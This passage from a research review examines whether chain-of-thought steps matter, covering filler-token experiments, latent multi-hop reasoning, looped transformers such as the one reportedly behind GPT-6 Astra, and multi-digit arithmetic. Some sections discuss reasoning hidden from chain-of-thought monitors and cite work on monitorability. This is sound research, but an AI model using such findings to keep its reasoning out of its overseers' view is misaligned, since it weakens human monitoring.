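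These results rule out the idea that models can only reproduce whole solutions they have seen. They are compatible with a weaker pattern-matching account, in which a model learns many short steps from its training text and combines them in new ways. The locality view is similar, and most mathematicians would agree that their own work relies on familiar techniques. But once the account allows for new and correct combinations of any length, it no longer describes something different from reasoning.

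The proofs do not show whether the text before them was meaningful. Kambhampati and colleagues distinguish a model's solution, which must make sense to others, from the tokens it writes before the solution. A valid proof could follow pages of confused notes. But the proof is itself a long text in which later steps depend on earlier ones, so the model must produce steps with the right content at least in the proof.

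### Which sceptical claim survives

A plausible chain of thought is not a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, and on some tasks models can learn to benefit from steps that have no valid connection to the problem. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that steps usually help through their form alone.

*State over Tokens* (2025) takes a position between the two. It treats the steps as the state of a computation, meaning the information that one forward pass leaves for the next. The tokens' role in that computation can differ from their meaning in English. For example, the calculation may depend on a number but not on the sentence around it.

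*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) gives some support to this view. Removing everything but numbers and symbols from the steps barely changed accuracy on multiplication and dynamic programming. Models could also store each intermediate number in a single special token that no person could read. This worked slightly better than ordinary steps for multiplying five-digit numbers, but worse on dynamic programming problems with larger values. Even without the wording, the models still used the steps on these tasks to store intermediate results.

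## Does the content of the steps matter?

Written steps give a model extra computation, because each token adds a forward pass, and they also put results in text that later passes can read. Researchers have tried to separate these two effects by changing the steps. Some replace the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. If the dots help as much as real steps do, the gain comes from the extra computation. Other researchers cut the steps short or insert an error. If the answer then changes, the model was using the information in the steps.

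### What filler can add

Filler tokens, such as dots, have no content, but they give the network more positions, so it can do more calculations in parallel. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed, so they carry no results back to the first layer. According to *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023), a model with L layers that writes M tokens of its own steps can carry out roughly M × L operations in sequence, while a model given M filler tokens can still carry out only L. With 60 layers and 100 tokens, that is about 6,000 sequential operations compared with 60.

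Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) point out in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that filler leaves a transformer within the complexity class TC0. Filler can still help when a short question requires many separate calculations. Goyal and colleagues prove that, assuming its attention has enough parameters, a two-layer transformer can do some tasks of this kind only if it has extra tokens.

### No gain for the models of 2023

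Wei and colleagues had found that dots did not improve LaMDA's performance, but they may have used too few. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) largely removed that doubt in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They had a 175-billion-parameter model write 100 chains of thought for each question, then replaced the chains with rows of dots, the longest of which had as many tokens as the longest chain. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tasks and fell slightly on two. Pfau and colleagues cite similar results for Claude 2 and GPT-3.5.

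Seven of the eight tasks were a weak test, because real steps changed accuracy on them by less than five points. On the eighth, AQuA, a set of algebra problems collected by Ling and colleagues, steps raised accuracy from 28% to 43% and dots added nothing.

Lanham and colleagues also tested whether the exact wording of the steps carried hidden information. They had a language model that could not see the question reword the beginning of each chain, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy stayed almost the same.

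### Training models to use filler

Pfau and colleagues chose a task that suits parallel computation. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the model must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every column, keeping only the last digit of each sum. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, since 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. A list of twelve strings contains 220 triples. With filler dots, the model can use each dot's position to add up one pair of strings, then use the next layer to look for a third string that completes the sum.

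A transformer with 34 million parameters solved every twelve-string test problem with filler, but only 66% without it, which is close to guessing, even after five times as many passes through the training data. It could learn the six-string version with or without filler. This is good evidence that the extra positions let a small network do something it otherwise could not.

But the network learned to use the dots only when half of its training examples had filler and the other half had the sums of all the pairs written out. When Pfau and colleagues trained on filler alone, with fourteen strings, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than they would expect without filler. Written steps that each depended on the previous one did not help either, presumably because the network cannot carry out such a procedure over a row of dots. So the difficulty that the learnability view describes applies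 to filler too.

A second task was to count pairs that add up to zero after applying a scrambling rule that appears only at the end of the input. The best runs scored 78.7% when answering directly, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with written steps. Filler gave about nine tenths of the benefit of written steps, on a problem designed to need no long sequence of operations.

Goyal and colleagues tried a more general kind of training. They pretrained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text with a special "pause" token inserted at random places, filling about a tenth of the positions. The model did not have to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned it on nine tasks with 10 or 50 pauses before each answer.

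This model beat an ordinary one on eight of the nine tasks. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage. The gain on GSM8K was only one point, from 7.5% to 8.5%, whereas writing out solutions roughly quadrupled the GSM8K score of Cobbe and colleagues' larger model. Pauses therefore helped most on a task that hardly needs written steps, and added very little on problems that benefit greatly from them.

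Adding pauses only during fine-tuning gave smaller and less consistent gains, and lowered the GSM8K score. Goyal and colleagues suggest that ordinary pretraining makes a model compute its answers quickly, and that later training does not easily undo this.

### Recent models use filler without special training

Pfau and colleagues expected that models might learn to use filler on their own if ordinary text gave them suitable practice, and some now have. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on 907 fairly easy competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately. One test used a count from 1 to 300 as filler, and another stated the problem five times in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

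| Model | Problem once | With filler | Problem five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |

Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as counting for Opus 4.5. One commenter suggested that telling the model it would get "extra space to process the problem" might have encouraged a better answer. Greenblatt then told the model this without supplying the filler, and accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as with neither the message nor the filler.

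Repeating a problem differs from adding filler because the repeated text has content. The network processes each word of the first copy without access to later words, but it can use the whole problem when processing any word of the second copy. This may be why repetition helped some weaker models, such as Qwen3, more than filler did. Repetition and filler helped the strongest Claude models about equally.

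Compared with the competition problems, Greenblatt found larger gains from filler on generated arithmetic, where Opus 4.5 improved from 46.8% to 58.7%. These results do not rule out that filler helps only with the arithmetic in the competition problems.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) compares 13 models and 17 kinds of filler. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication but nothing on arithmetic with several operations, and GLM-5 gained nothing significant on either. The largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. That model often wrote out its reasoning despite instructions, and the researchers discarded those answers, which probably left the easier problems.

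The position of the added words matters as well. Repeating the word "pause" after a multiplication question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 8.9 points, while repeating it before the question raised accuracy by only 1.6. Extra computation explains the difference, because the model cannot work on the question while processing tokens that come before it.

Another experiment by Baherwani and colleagues counts against that explanation. They blocked the filler positions of Qwen3 235B from attending to any earlier text, including the question. On multiplication problems with no examples in the prompt, accuracy was 57.3% without filler, 60.9% with ordinary filler and 60.7% with blocked filler. The blocked positions had no access to the question and so could not work on it. The gain with blocked filler must therefore have had another cause, perhaps a change in how the model distributes its attention.

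The choice of filler can also affect how a model responds. When the filler was a list of animals or fruits, Qwen3.5 397B's accuracy on multiplication fell from 90.6% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports gains of up to 12 points for open models on multiple-choice questions, but severe losses for most of them with more than 64 padding tokens. A change in accuracy when filler is added is therefore weak evidence of hidden calculation unless researchers also examine the network's internal activity.

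### What happens at the filler positions

Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large models with openly available weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither is a reasoning model. The researchers used four tasks with clear intermediate values:

- **One fact:** add a number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93.
- **Two facts:** add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.
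- **Letter:** give a letter of a name that the model must first recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana.
- **Equations:** given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, find 3da − 79.

The prompt included five examples that also contained filler. The table shows percentage accuracy without filler and with one of the more helpful amounts of filler.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, none | DeepSeek V3, filler | Kimi K2, none | Kimi K2, filler |
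|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | 54 | 72 | not reported | not reported |
| Two facts | 21.1 | 24.1 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Letter | 61 | 70 | 69 | 75 |
| Equations | 31.1 | 61.0 | 18.4 | 36.4 |

Filler made of dots, counting or the alphabet gave similar gains. Scrambled numbers or letters did about 10 points worse on the one-fact task, so filler seems to work best when it is easy to ignore. A later model, Kimi K2.5, also improved when it wrote the filler itself.

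Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the network was computing. This method takes the list of numbers at some position in an intermediate layer and applies the final operation that normally turns the top layer's list into token probabilities. The most probable token roughly indicates what the list encodes.

On the two-fact task, the first number (74 for tungsten, for example) was easiest to read at the early dots, and the second (6 for carbon) at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

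A readable value might still play no part in the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this by transplanting the network's stored results at the filler positions from one problem into another, using 500 pairs of one-fact problems that added the same number to different facts. If the filler positions held the fact, the transplant should push the model towards the other problem's answer. That answer rose from 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking of possible tokens, and the model gave it 13% of the time. With the equations, that answer rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it 6.4% of the time.

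The most precise test used the two-fact task. When the problems differed in their first number, transplanting all the filler positions moved the answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the 12 positions where that number was readable moved it up 65, and transplanting the other 41 moved it up 12. This is strong evidence that the models use particular filler positions to hold particular results. The blocked-filler result in Qwen3 is compatible with this because it came from a different model and task, but the two results together mean that filler can help in more than one way.

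Brauer and colleagues then compared filler with written steps. They used 500 equation problems in each of three conditions and recorded where each value in the calculation became readable. In the example above, those values are 51, 102, 81, 243 and 164.

With no filler, all the values appeared at the answer position, earlier ones in lower layers and later ones in higher layers. With 25 dots, the values kept this order across layers but were spread across the dots. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler computation therefore looked more like an ordinary single pass spread over more positions than like a written derivation. Brauer and colleagues caution that the comparison is visual and covers a single task, but the pattern is what the theory predicts if filler adds room without adding depth.

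Filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a chain of equations, even though each value depends on the last. The model probably already had enough depth, since it has about 60 layers and the chain has only a handful of operations. The extra positions may have given it more chances to find the relevant equations and carry out each operation correctly.

### Cutting the steps short and inserting errors

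Lanham and colleagues also tested whether their model used the content of its own steps. They cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer. In a second test, another model put a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there.

In one problem, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population own at least four. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the model's steps. The model calculated 6% and chose 4.67%, although the question still gave 24% and 7.2% was among the options.

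The table covers five of the eight tasks. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed, averaged over the different places where the cut or the mistake could fall. All figures are percentages.

| Task | Correct, direct | Correct, with steps | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28 | 43 | 44 | 52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 26 | 31 |
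| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 12 | 21 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 71 | 66 | 12 | 23 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 2 | 7 |

The model depended heavily on its steps for algebra and hardly at all for easy science questions, which it could already answer directly. On LogiQA, its answers also often depended on the steps, but the steps barely improved accuracy, so they must have changed right answers to wrong ones nearly as often as the reverse.

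Larger models depended less on their steps. On seven of the eight tasks, writing steps changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter model. On addition problems, the steps mattered more when there were more numbers to add. A model seems to use the content of its steps mainly when it cannot do the task without them.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) had 13 newer models finish partial solutions to GSM8K problems. The partial solutions either contained one wrong calculation or were correct but included irrelevant remarks, such as a character's favourite number. Each comparison used 100 problems, so differences of a few points mean little. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

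| Model | Correct start | Start with an arithmetic error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Irrelevant remarks barely changed the average, which was 97.8% without them and 97.4% with them. The small models were harmed by wrong numbers that later steps needed. In one problem, the given part stated that 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 and answered 27 instead of the correct 28.

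The strong models' resistance to errors does not mean they ignored the steps. When a solution gave 40 − 7 as 89, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the mistake, wrote 33 and continued from there. It had to read the error to correct it, and it had room to write the correction. Having room to write also makes another test in the paper hard to interpret. When Aravindan and Kejriwal removed some of the steps and asked for the final answer, average accuracy fell by only two points, but some models wrote the missing steps before answering.

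### Filler compared with real steps

Filler usually gives only a small part of the benefit of real steps. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% when answering directly, 51.0% with filler and 90.6% when it could reason in writing, so filler closed about 13% of the gap. Longer filler would not have closed the rest, since counting to 3,000 gave 50.2%. Accuracy should have kept rising with longer filler if the number of tokens were what mattered.

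The serial view predicts this pattern well. Filler recovered nearly all the benefit of steps on Pfau and colleagues' second task, which needs no long sequence of operations, and far less on competition problems, which usually involve one. But the competition problems are short enough that a lack of layers may not be the main obstacle. The learnability view explains the gap equally well, because a model that has learned to do each small operation from written text needs its earlier results in the text.

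If the locality view is right, written results should also help more than dots. However, filler improved answers to the letter questions, which require a model to recall a name and then use it, even though the name never appeared in the text. Writing the connecting fact, such as the name, makes the second step easier but is not always necessary.

Inserted errors are a better test than filler of the sceptical view that the form of reasoning is enough. A row of dots has neither the form nor the content of reasoning, while a solution with one wrong number keeps the form almost perfectly. If form were enough, the wrong number should have had little effect on small models, but their accuracy collapsed.

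It is still unclear why the maze models learned more from swapped traces than from correct ones. They may have used the extra tokens as filler, but Pfau and colleagues' networks needed examples with meaningful steps before they could do that, and the swapped traces contained no valid steps for the maze being solved. Nobody has yet examined the internal workings of the maze models, as Brauer and colleagues did with their own models, to find out what they compute while they generate a trace.

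## How much can a model work out without writing?

If intermediate steps help mainly by adding serial computation, a model that answers directly should manage short chains of reasoning but fail on long ones. Making the model deeper without having it write more should also help about as much as the steps do. Researchers have tested the first prediction mostly with multi-hop questions, which require a model to look up several facts in order. They have tested the second with networks that run the same layers more than once.

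### Two facts in one pass

"Who is the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'?" is a two-hop question. The first hop leads from the song to Stevie Wonder, whom researchers call the bridge entity, and the second leads from him to his mother, Lula Mae Hardaway. A model that writes steps can write his name and then look up his mother. To answer directly, it must identify him in its lower layers and use the result in higher ones, because information only moves up through the layers within a pass.

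*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews good evidence that this happens. In 2024, Biran and colleagues found that early layers identified the bridge entity and later layers used it to complete the answer. Many failures occurred because the network identified the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it. Biran and colleagues could correct such errors by back-patching, which copies a hidden state (the list of numbers at one position) from a later layer into an earlier one and reruns the layers above it. Another 2024 study, led by Sohee Yang, found that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to apply it to the second hop.

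In some small networks, the number of layers directly limits the number of hops. Pan and colleagues describe a transformer that Brinkmann and colleagues trained to find paths through trees. It worked backwards from the goal, climbing one level per layer. Training data is another constraint. Yao and colleagues found that the data needed to learn direct answers grows exponentially with the number of hops, although training on shorter questions first reduces it considerably. A model with enough layers may therefore still fail on a long chain because it was trained on too few examples.

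Real questions also allow shortcuts, since a model may have seen the song and the mother's name in the same document. When Yang and colleagues filtered out such questions, GPT-4o rarely answered correctly without writing out steps, and its few correct answers could have come from documents the filter missed.

### Facts that a model could combine only in writing

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) avoided this problem by teaching models invented facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked the models, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?"

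The data contained 693 such pairs of facts. For 450 of them, the models also trained on the two-hop question, with both direct answers and answers that named the spouse first. This gave them practice at combining facts. For the other 243, the models trained only on the separate facts.

On those 243, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them if they wrote the spouse's name first. When they answered directly, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues measured the probability that the two open models assigned to the correct city and found it was about the same as for a city taken from another question, so the models had not even partly learned to combine the facts without writing the name.

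A simple lack of depth is unlikely to explain this, because Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and the question needs two lookups. The order in which the network stores its facts could still matter. If the birthplace is stored in lower layers than the marriage, the forward pass has already gone through those layers by the time it identifies Hay. But if the order were random, the model should still answer about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training only lower layers on the marriages and only higher layers on the birthplaces, and direct answers did not improve.

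They next added a training objective that pushed a middle layer to represent the spouse whenever the network was given a two-hop question. The network learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

The model began to answer correctly without writing out steps when both facts appeared in the same training document, as the locality view predicts. It also did so without any fine-tuning when both facts were in the prompt. Locality in the training text cannot explain the second result, but in that case the model did not have to recall either fact from its weights.

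The last experiment counts against a strict version of the locality view. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented first facts, such as a fictional person's favourite programming language, and then asked questions that also required a real second fact, such as who created that language. No document had mentioned the fictional person together with the creator. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly when answering directly, compared with about 65% when asked for the real fact alone.

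It therefore helps if the two facts appear together, but it is not necessary. Balesni and colleagues could not explain why one real fact helps so much. A plausible reason is that a real programming language appears in the training data in many contexts and roles, so the model can retrieve facts about it from more than one internal representation. Hay appeared in only a few kinds of sentence.

### The limit in recent models

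Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, returned to real facts but combined them in ways unlikely to appear in any document. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. A three-hop question might require finding an element's atomic number, then the US state that joined the union in that position, and then that state's motto. The table gives the percentage of correct direct answers. The filler was a count from 1 to 300.

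| Model | Two hops | Two hops, filler | Three hops | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17 | 31 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46 | 60 | 18 | 34 |

GPT-4 scored 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop ones, while always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Every model was at or near chance on four-hop questions. The questions were easy, since Claude Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right when it could reason in writing. The Gemini figures are less certain because Gemini's reasoning cannot be switched off. Greenblatt counted answers with visible reasoning as wrong, and estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had seriously inflated the scores.

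The accuracy of direct answers drops most when one lookup depends on the result of another. Opus 4.5 could add two recalled numbers, such as an age and an atomic number, 85.7% of the time. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the model answered correctly 7.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 36.0%. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but Opus 4.5 almost always recalled single facts of this kind correctly. A network can recall two numbers in parallel, but it needs their sum before it can look up the element.

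Even so, Opus 4.5 has enough layers for four dependent lookups. Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, so that the model only had to match entries. With the problem and tables repeated, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. How many operations a model can chain in a single pass therefore depends on what each one involves, and recalling a fact from the weights seems to use far more of the network than finding it in the prompt. Accuracy also depends on how well the model knows the facts. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31% to 52% when Greenblatt restricted them to more prominent facts.

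These results explain how direct answers could improve so much after GPT-4 even though, as Sheffield and colleagues found, model depth has grown little in recent years. A network that recalls one fact in fewer layers has more layers left to recall the next.

The gap is similar in mathematics. Opus 4.5 solved half as many of Greenblatt's competition problems when it answered directly as when it wrote out its reasoning. The difficulty of the problems that models could solve directly then rose sharply in September 2026. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) reports early tests indicating that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could directly solve competition problems that take people about 30 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that take people two to three minutes, and that time had been doubling about once a year.

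Subramani at first suspected that Astra had trained on the test problems, so wrote new multi-hop questions. Four of them identify a city whose airport is named after an inventor, then ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. The four versions differ in how they identify the city. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without reasoning tokens.

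| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100 | 30 |
| The national capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 70 | 0 |
| The same, but with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62 | 4 |
| The same, but with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20 | 0 |

Subramani ran each question 20 or 50 times per model, so the difference between 70% and 62% could be due to chance. The gap between the models is too consistent for that, since Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle four or five hops and Sol two or three. A few hand-written questions cannot give a reliable average, but accuracy fell steadily as hops were added, as the serial view predicts.

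### Running the same layers again

Astra's design may be part of the reason. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes its hidden states through the same layers several times before producing a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites a press report that Astra's approach resembles one Geiping and colleagues introduced in 2025.

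Continuous thought is another way to add depth without words. Coconut, a system that Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, feeds the network's final hidden state back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token.

Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, define the three procedures in a way that makes them easy to compare. Let x be the question and let TF stand for one run of the network. Each procedure repeats a single line:

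- **Written steps:** text ← text followed by TF(text), where the text starts as x
- **Continuous thought:** h ← TF(x, h), where h is a hidden state
- **Looped transformer:** H ← TF(H), where H holds the hidden states at every position and starts as the encoded question

In the last two, the model turns hidden states into an answer only after the final repetition.

Xu and Sato treat a calculation as a graph in which arrows lead from each operation to the ones that need its result. The graph's size is the number of operations, and its depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation depends on the one before. A model that writes out its steps can do the calculation in a number of tokens proportional to the size, because each token records one result. A model that uses loops or continuous thoughts needs only a number of repetitions proportional to the depth, because a large enough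 hidden state can hold many results at once.

In the cup problem with 64 swaps, merging the swaps in pairs takes 63 operations but only six rounds, so a looped model could finish in about six loops. With repeated squaring, every operation depends on the one before, so looping doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps.

This gives hidden reasoning a proven advantage on problems that parallelise well. TCᵏ is the class of problems that TC0-style circuits can solve when their depth grows as (log n)ᵏ. With about (log n)ᵏ repetitions, looped transformers and continuous thought solve exactly the problems in TCᵏ, while the same number of written steps can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹. About log n loops are therefore enough to track five cups, whereas log n written tokens are too few if TC0 is smaller than NC1.

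The theorem covers the number of repetitions, not the total computation. A looped model recalculates every position on every repetition, whereas a model that writes can reuse stored results. The proof also lets the hidden states grow with the size of the problem, but a real model's hidden states have a fixed size.

Experiments have supported the idea only in part. Hao and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model, to use continuous thoughts. On GSM8K, this worked clearly better than answering directly but worse than writing out the steps. On a logic task that required searching through many possible paths, it worked better than writing out the steps. Saunshi and colleagues reported in 2025 that a few layers run many times could nearly match a much deeper ordinary network on artificial reasoning tasks, although looped models were worse at storing facts. Geiping and colleagues' 3.5-billion-parameter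 model improved on reasoning tests as they increased the number of loops, up to a point.

Astra is the most capable model reported to use this design, but it differs from Sol in more than architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributes Astra's gain to its greater general capability, not to recurrent depth. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) write that better text prediction and some architectural changes both improve reasoning without written steps. They measure text prediction by perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the text that follows. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) also finds a strong correlation between low perplexity before fine-tuning and the ability to answer directly.

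The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka doubts that looping is why Astra's chains of thought have become shorter. According to the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (2026), he argues that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write less. This is a good explanation of the shorter chains, but it does not explain how Astra answers five-hop questions without writing out any reasoning.

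Subramani objects that "more intelligent" is not a mechanism, and suggests that looping gives the network several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. The older experiments make this plausible, because back-patching helped by returning a late result to lower layers, and a loop does the same in normal operation. If Subramani is right, looping could help with multi-hop questions much more than the added depth alone would suggest. Separating this effect from better recall would require training looped and ordinary models of equal depth on the same data.

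### What writing adds to depth

A written token is one item from a fixed list, so writing a result rounds it. Suppose a network should store 12 but stores 12.1, then doubles it five times. It gets 387.2, but if it rounds after each step, it gets the correct 384. Networks do not store numbers this simply, but a small error in a hidden state can grow in the same way over many loops, as in Takanami and Pehlevan's analysis of repeated updates.

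Rounding can also make things worse. If the network had stored 12.6, rounding would give 13 and a final result of 416, further off than the unrounded 403.2. A model that reasons in hidden states can avoid committing to one value too early, and Xu and Sato cite work showing that Coconut can explore several lines of reasoning at once. That may be why it did well on the search task.

Written steps have another advantage when the model chooses tokens at random. Xu and Sato show that chains with random choices can estimate how many solutions some problems have, such as how many ways a graph can be coloured, when an exact count is infeasible. A hidden process with no randomness cannot always match this. But the advantage comes from randomness, not language, so adding randomness to the hidden process might remove it.

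Writing out an intermediate answer can also help the model recall the next fact. Balesni and colleagues suggest that training on "Russ's spouse is Hay" teaches the network to represent Hay in a form suited to producing the name, while training on "Hay was born in Showing" teaches it to recall the birthplace when the name is an input. The two representations may not match, so a network that has identified Hay internally may still be unable to look up the birthplace. Once it writes "Hay", the name enters the first layer as it did when the network learned the birthplace.

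If this hypothesis is right, looping can return a result to the lower layers, but the result may not be in a form they can use. The network has to learn to produce a usable form separately, and ordinary text is of little use for training this because it contains the correct next token but no correct values for hidden steps. To get around this, Hao and colleagues first trained Coconut on written solutions, then replaced the steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. Without this gradual schedule, Coconut did no better on GSM8K than a model that answered directly.

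## Multi-digit arithmetic: unable to compute or unable to learn?

A network that cannot answer a question directly may have too few layers for the calculation, or it may have enough layers but not have learned to use them. Researchers often use long addition and multiplication to distinguish these two cases, because a program can generate as many new problems as they need and grade every answer exactly. Each operation has a well-known algorithm, so the program can also write out correct intermediate steps. Using longer numbers makes the problems harder without changing the task.

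### One product, digit by digit

To multiply 47 by 86 on paper, a person finds 47 × 6 = 282 and 47 × 80 = 3,760, then adds them to get 4,042. They can also do the same calculation column by column.

| Column | Products of digits | Total with carry | Digit written | Carried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 6 = 42 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| Tens | 7 × 8 + 4 × 6 = 80 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
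| Thousands | none | 4 | 4 | 0 |

In general, let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the right and starting at 0. The total for column k is

Tₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k) + rₖ₋₁

where rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to its right. The last digit of Tₖ goes into the answer and the rest becomes the next carry.

A model that writes a four-digit product in the usual order must produce the thousands digit before writing anything about the other columns. That digit can depend on the last digits of the numbers being multiplied. For example, 47 × 86 = 4,042, but 46 × 86 = 3,956.

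Even a direct answer to a multi-digit arithmetic problem takes several forward passes, because the model writes one token for each digit or short group of digits. If it writes the units first, it can use the early digits to help compute the later ones.

### Scratchpads and digit order

In 2021, GPT-3 struggled to add numbers of more than three digits. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 addition problems with up to eight digits, some with a scratchpad for intermediate steps and some without. For 29 + 57, the scratchpad recorded a 6 with a carry of 1, then an 8 with a carry of 0, then the answer. Models with a scratchpad solved such problems if they were above a certain size, but even the largest model without one, at a billion parameters, did not. On problems with nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while larger models with one did better than smaller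 ones.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, trained networks with about 10 million parameters from random weights, so that the networks had no earlier practice with written explanations. They compared four ways of writing a sum such as 128 + 367:

- **Plain:** 495.
- **Reversed:** 594, with the units first.
- **Short scratchpad:** the digit and carry for each column, then 495.
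- **Detailed scratchpad:** also the digits still to be added and the answer so far, then 495.

Networks reached 100% accuracy with every training format except the plain one, and they needed fewer examples when the format was more detailed.

Reversing the digits works because each new digit then depends on only two digits of the question and a carry. The network can even infer the carry from what it has written. If 8 + 7 gave a 5, the column must have carried, because 5 is smaller than 8. This doesn't work for multiplication, where the network can't tell from the 2 at the end of 4,042 that 7 × 6 carried a 4.

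The layout of the steps can also affect how fast a model learns. In *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a small network needed about 60,000 training iterations to learn to add four three-digit numbers directly. It needed 10,000 when it first regrouped the digits by column, and 1,000 when it also wrote each column's total. The network could learn to compute the answer without the steps, but they made learning up to 60 times faster.

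Not every training example has to show the steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models trained on a mixture of multiplication problems with and without intermediate steps. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included the steps, the models' most probable answers were almost always wrong. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100%. The models had probably already learned to multiply in steps from the minority of examples that showed them, but still usually answered without steps, so reinforcement learning only had to make them write out the steps more often.

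### What models can multiply directly

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri et al., 2023) used multiplication as one of its three main test tasks, and models of that period were very bad at it. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) reports that when GPT-4 answered directly, it solved 4% of problems with two four-digit numbers and none with two five-digit numbers. When it wrote out the steps, it solved 77% of the four-digit problems and 44% of the five-digit ones, but only 3% of seven-digit problems and no nine-digit ones.

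Newer models do much better. Baherwani and colleagues asked 13 models to multiply four-digit numbers without intermediate steps. GPT-5.2 was right 33.2% of the time and GPT-5.5 was right 98.5% of the time, although the researchers could not force these two models to begin with the answer. Among open-weight models, Qwen3 235B scored 69.6%, while the later Qwen3.5 397B scored 99.3% through a commercial service and 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves.

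*Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (Kreitner, Hager et al., 2025) tested eight leading models on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. The models added well with or without reasoning, but they still multiplied badly unless they reasoned at length. Hard calculations took 5,000 to 30,000 tokens each. Kreitner and colleagues told the models not to use calculators but could not check whether the closed models complied.

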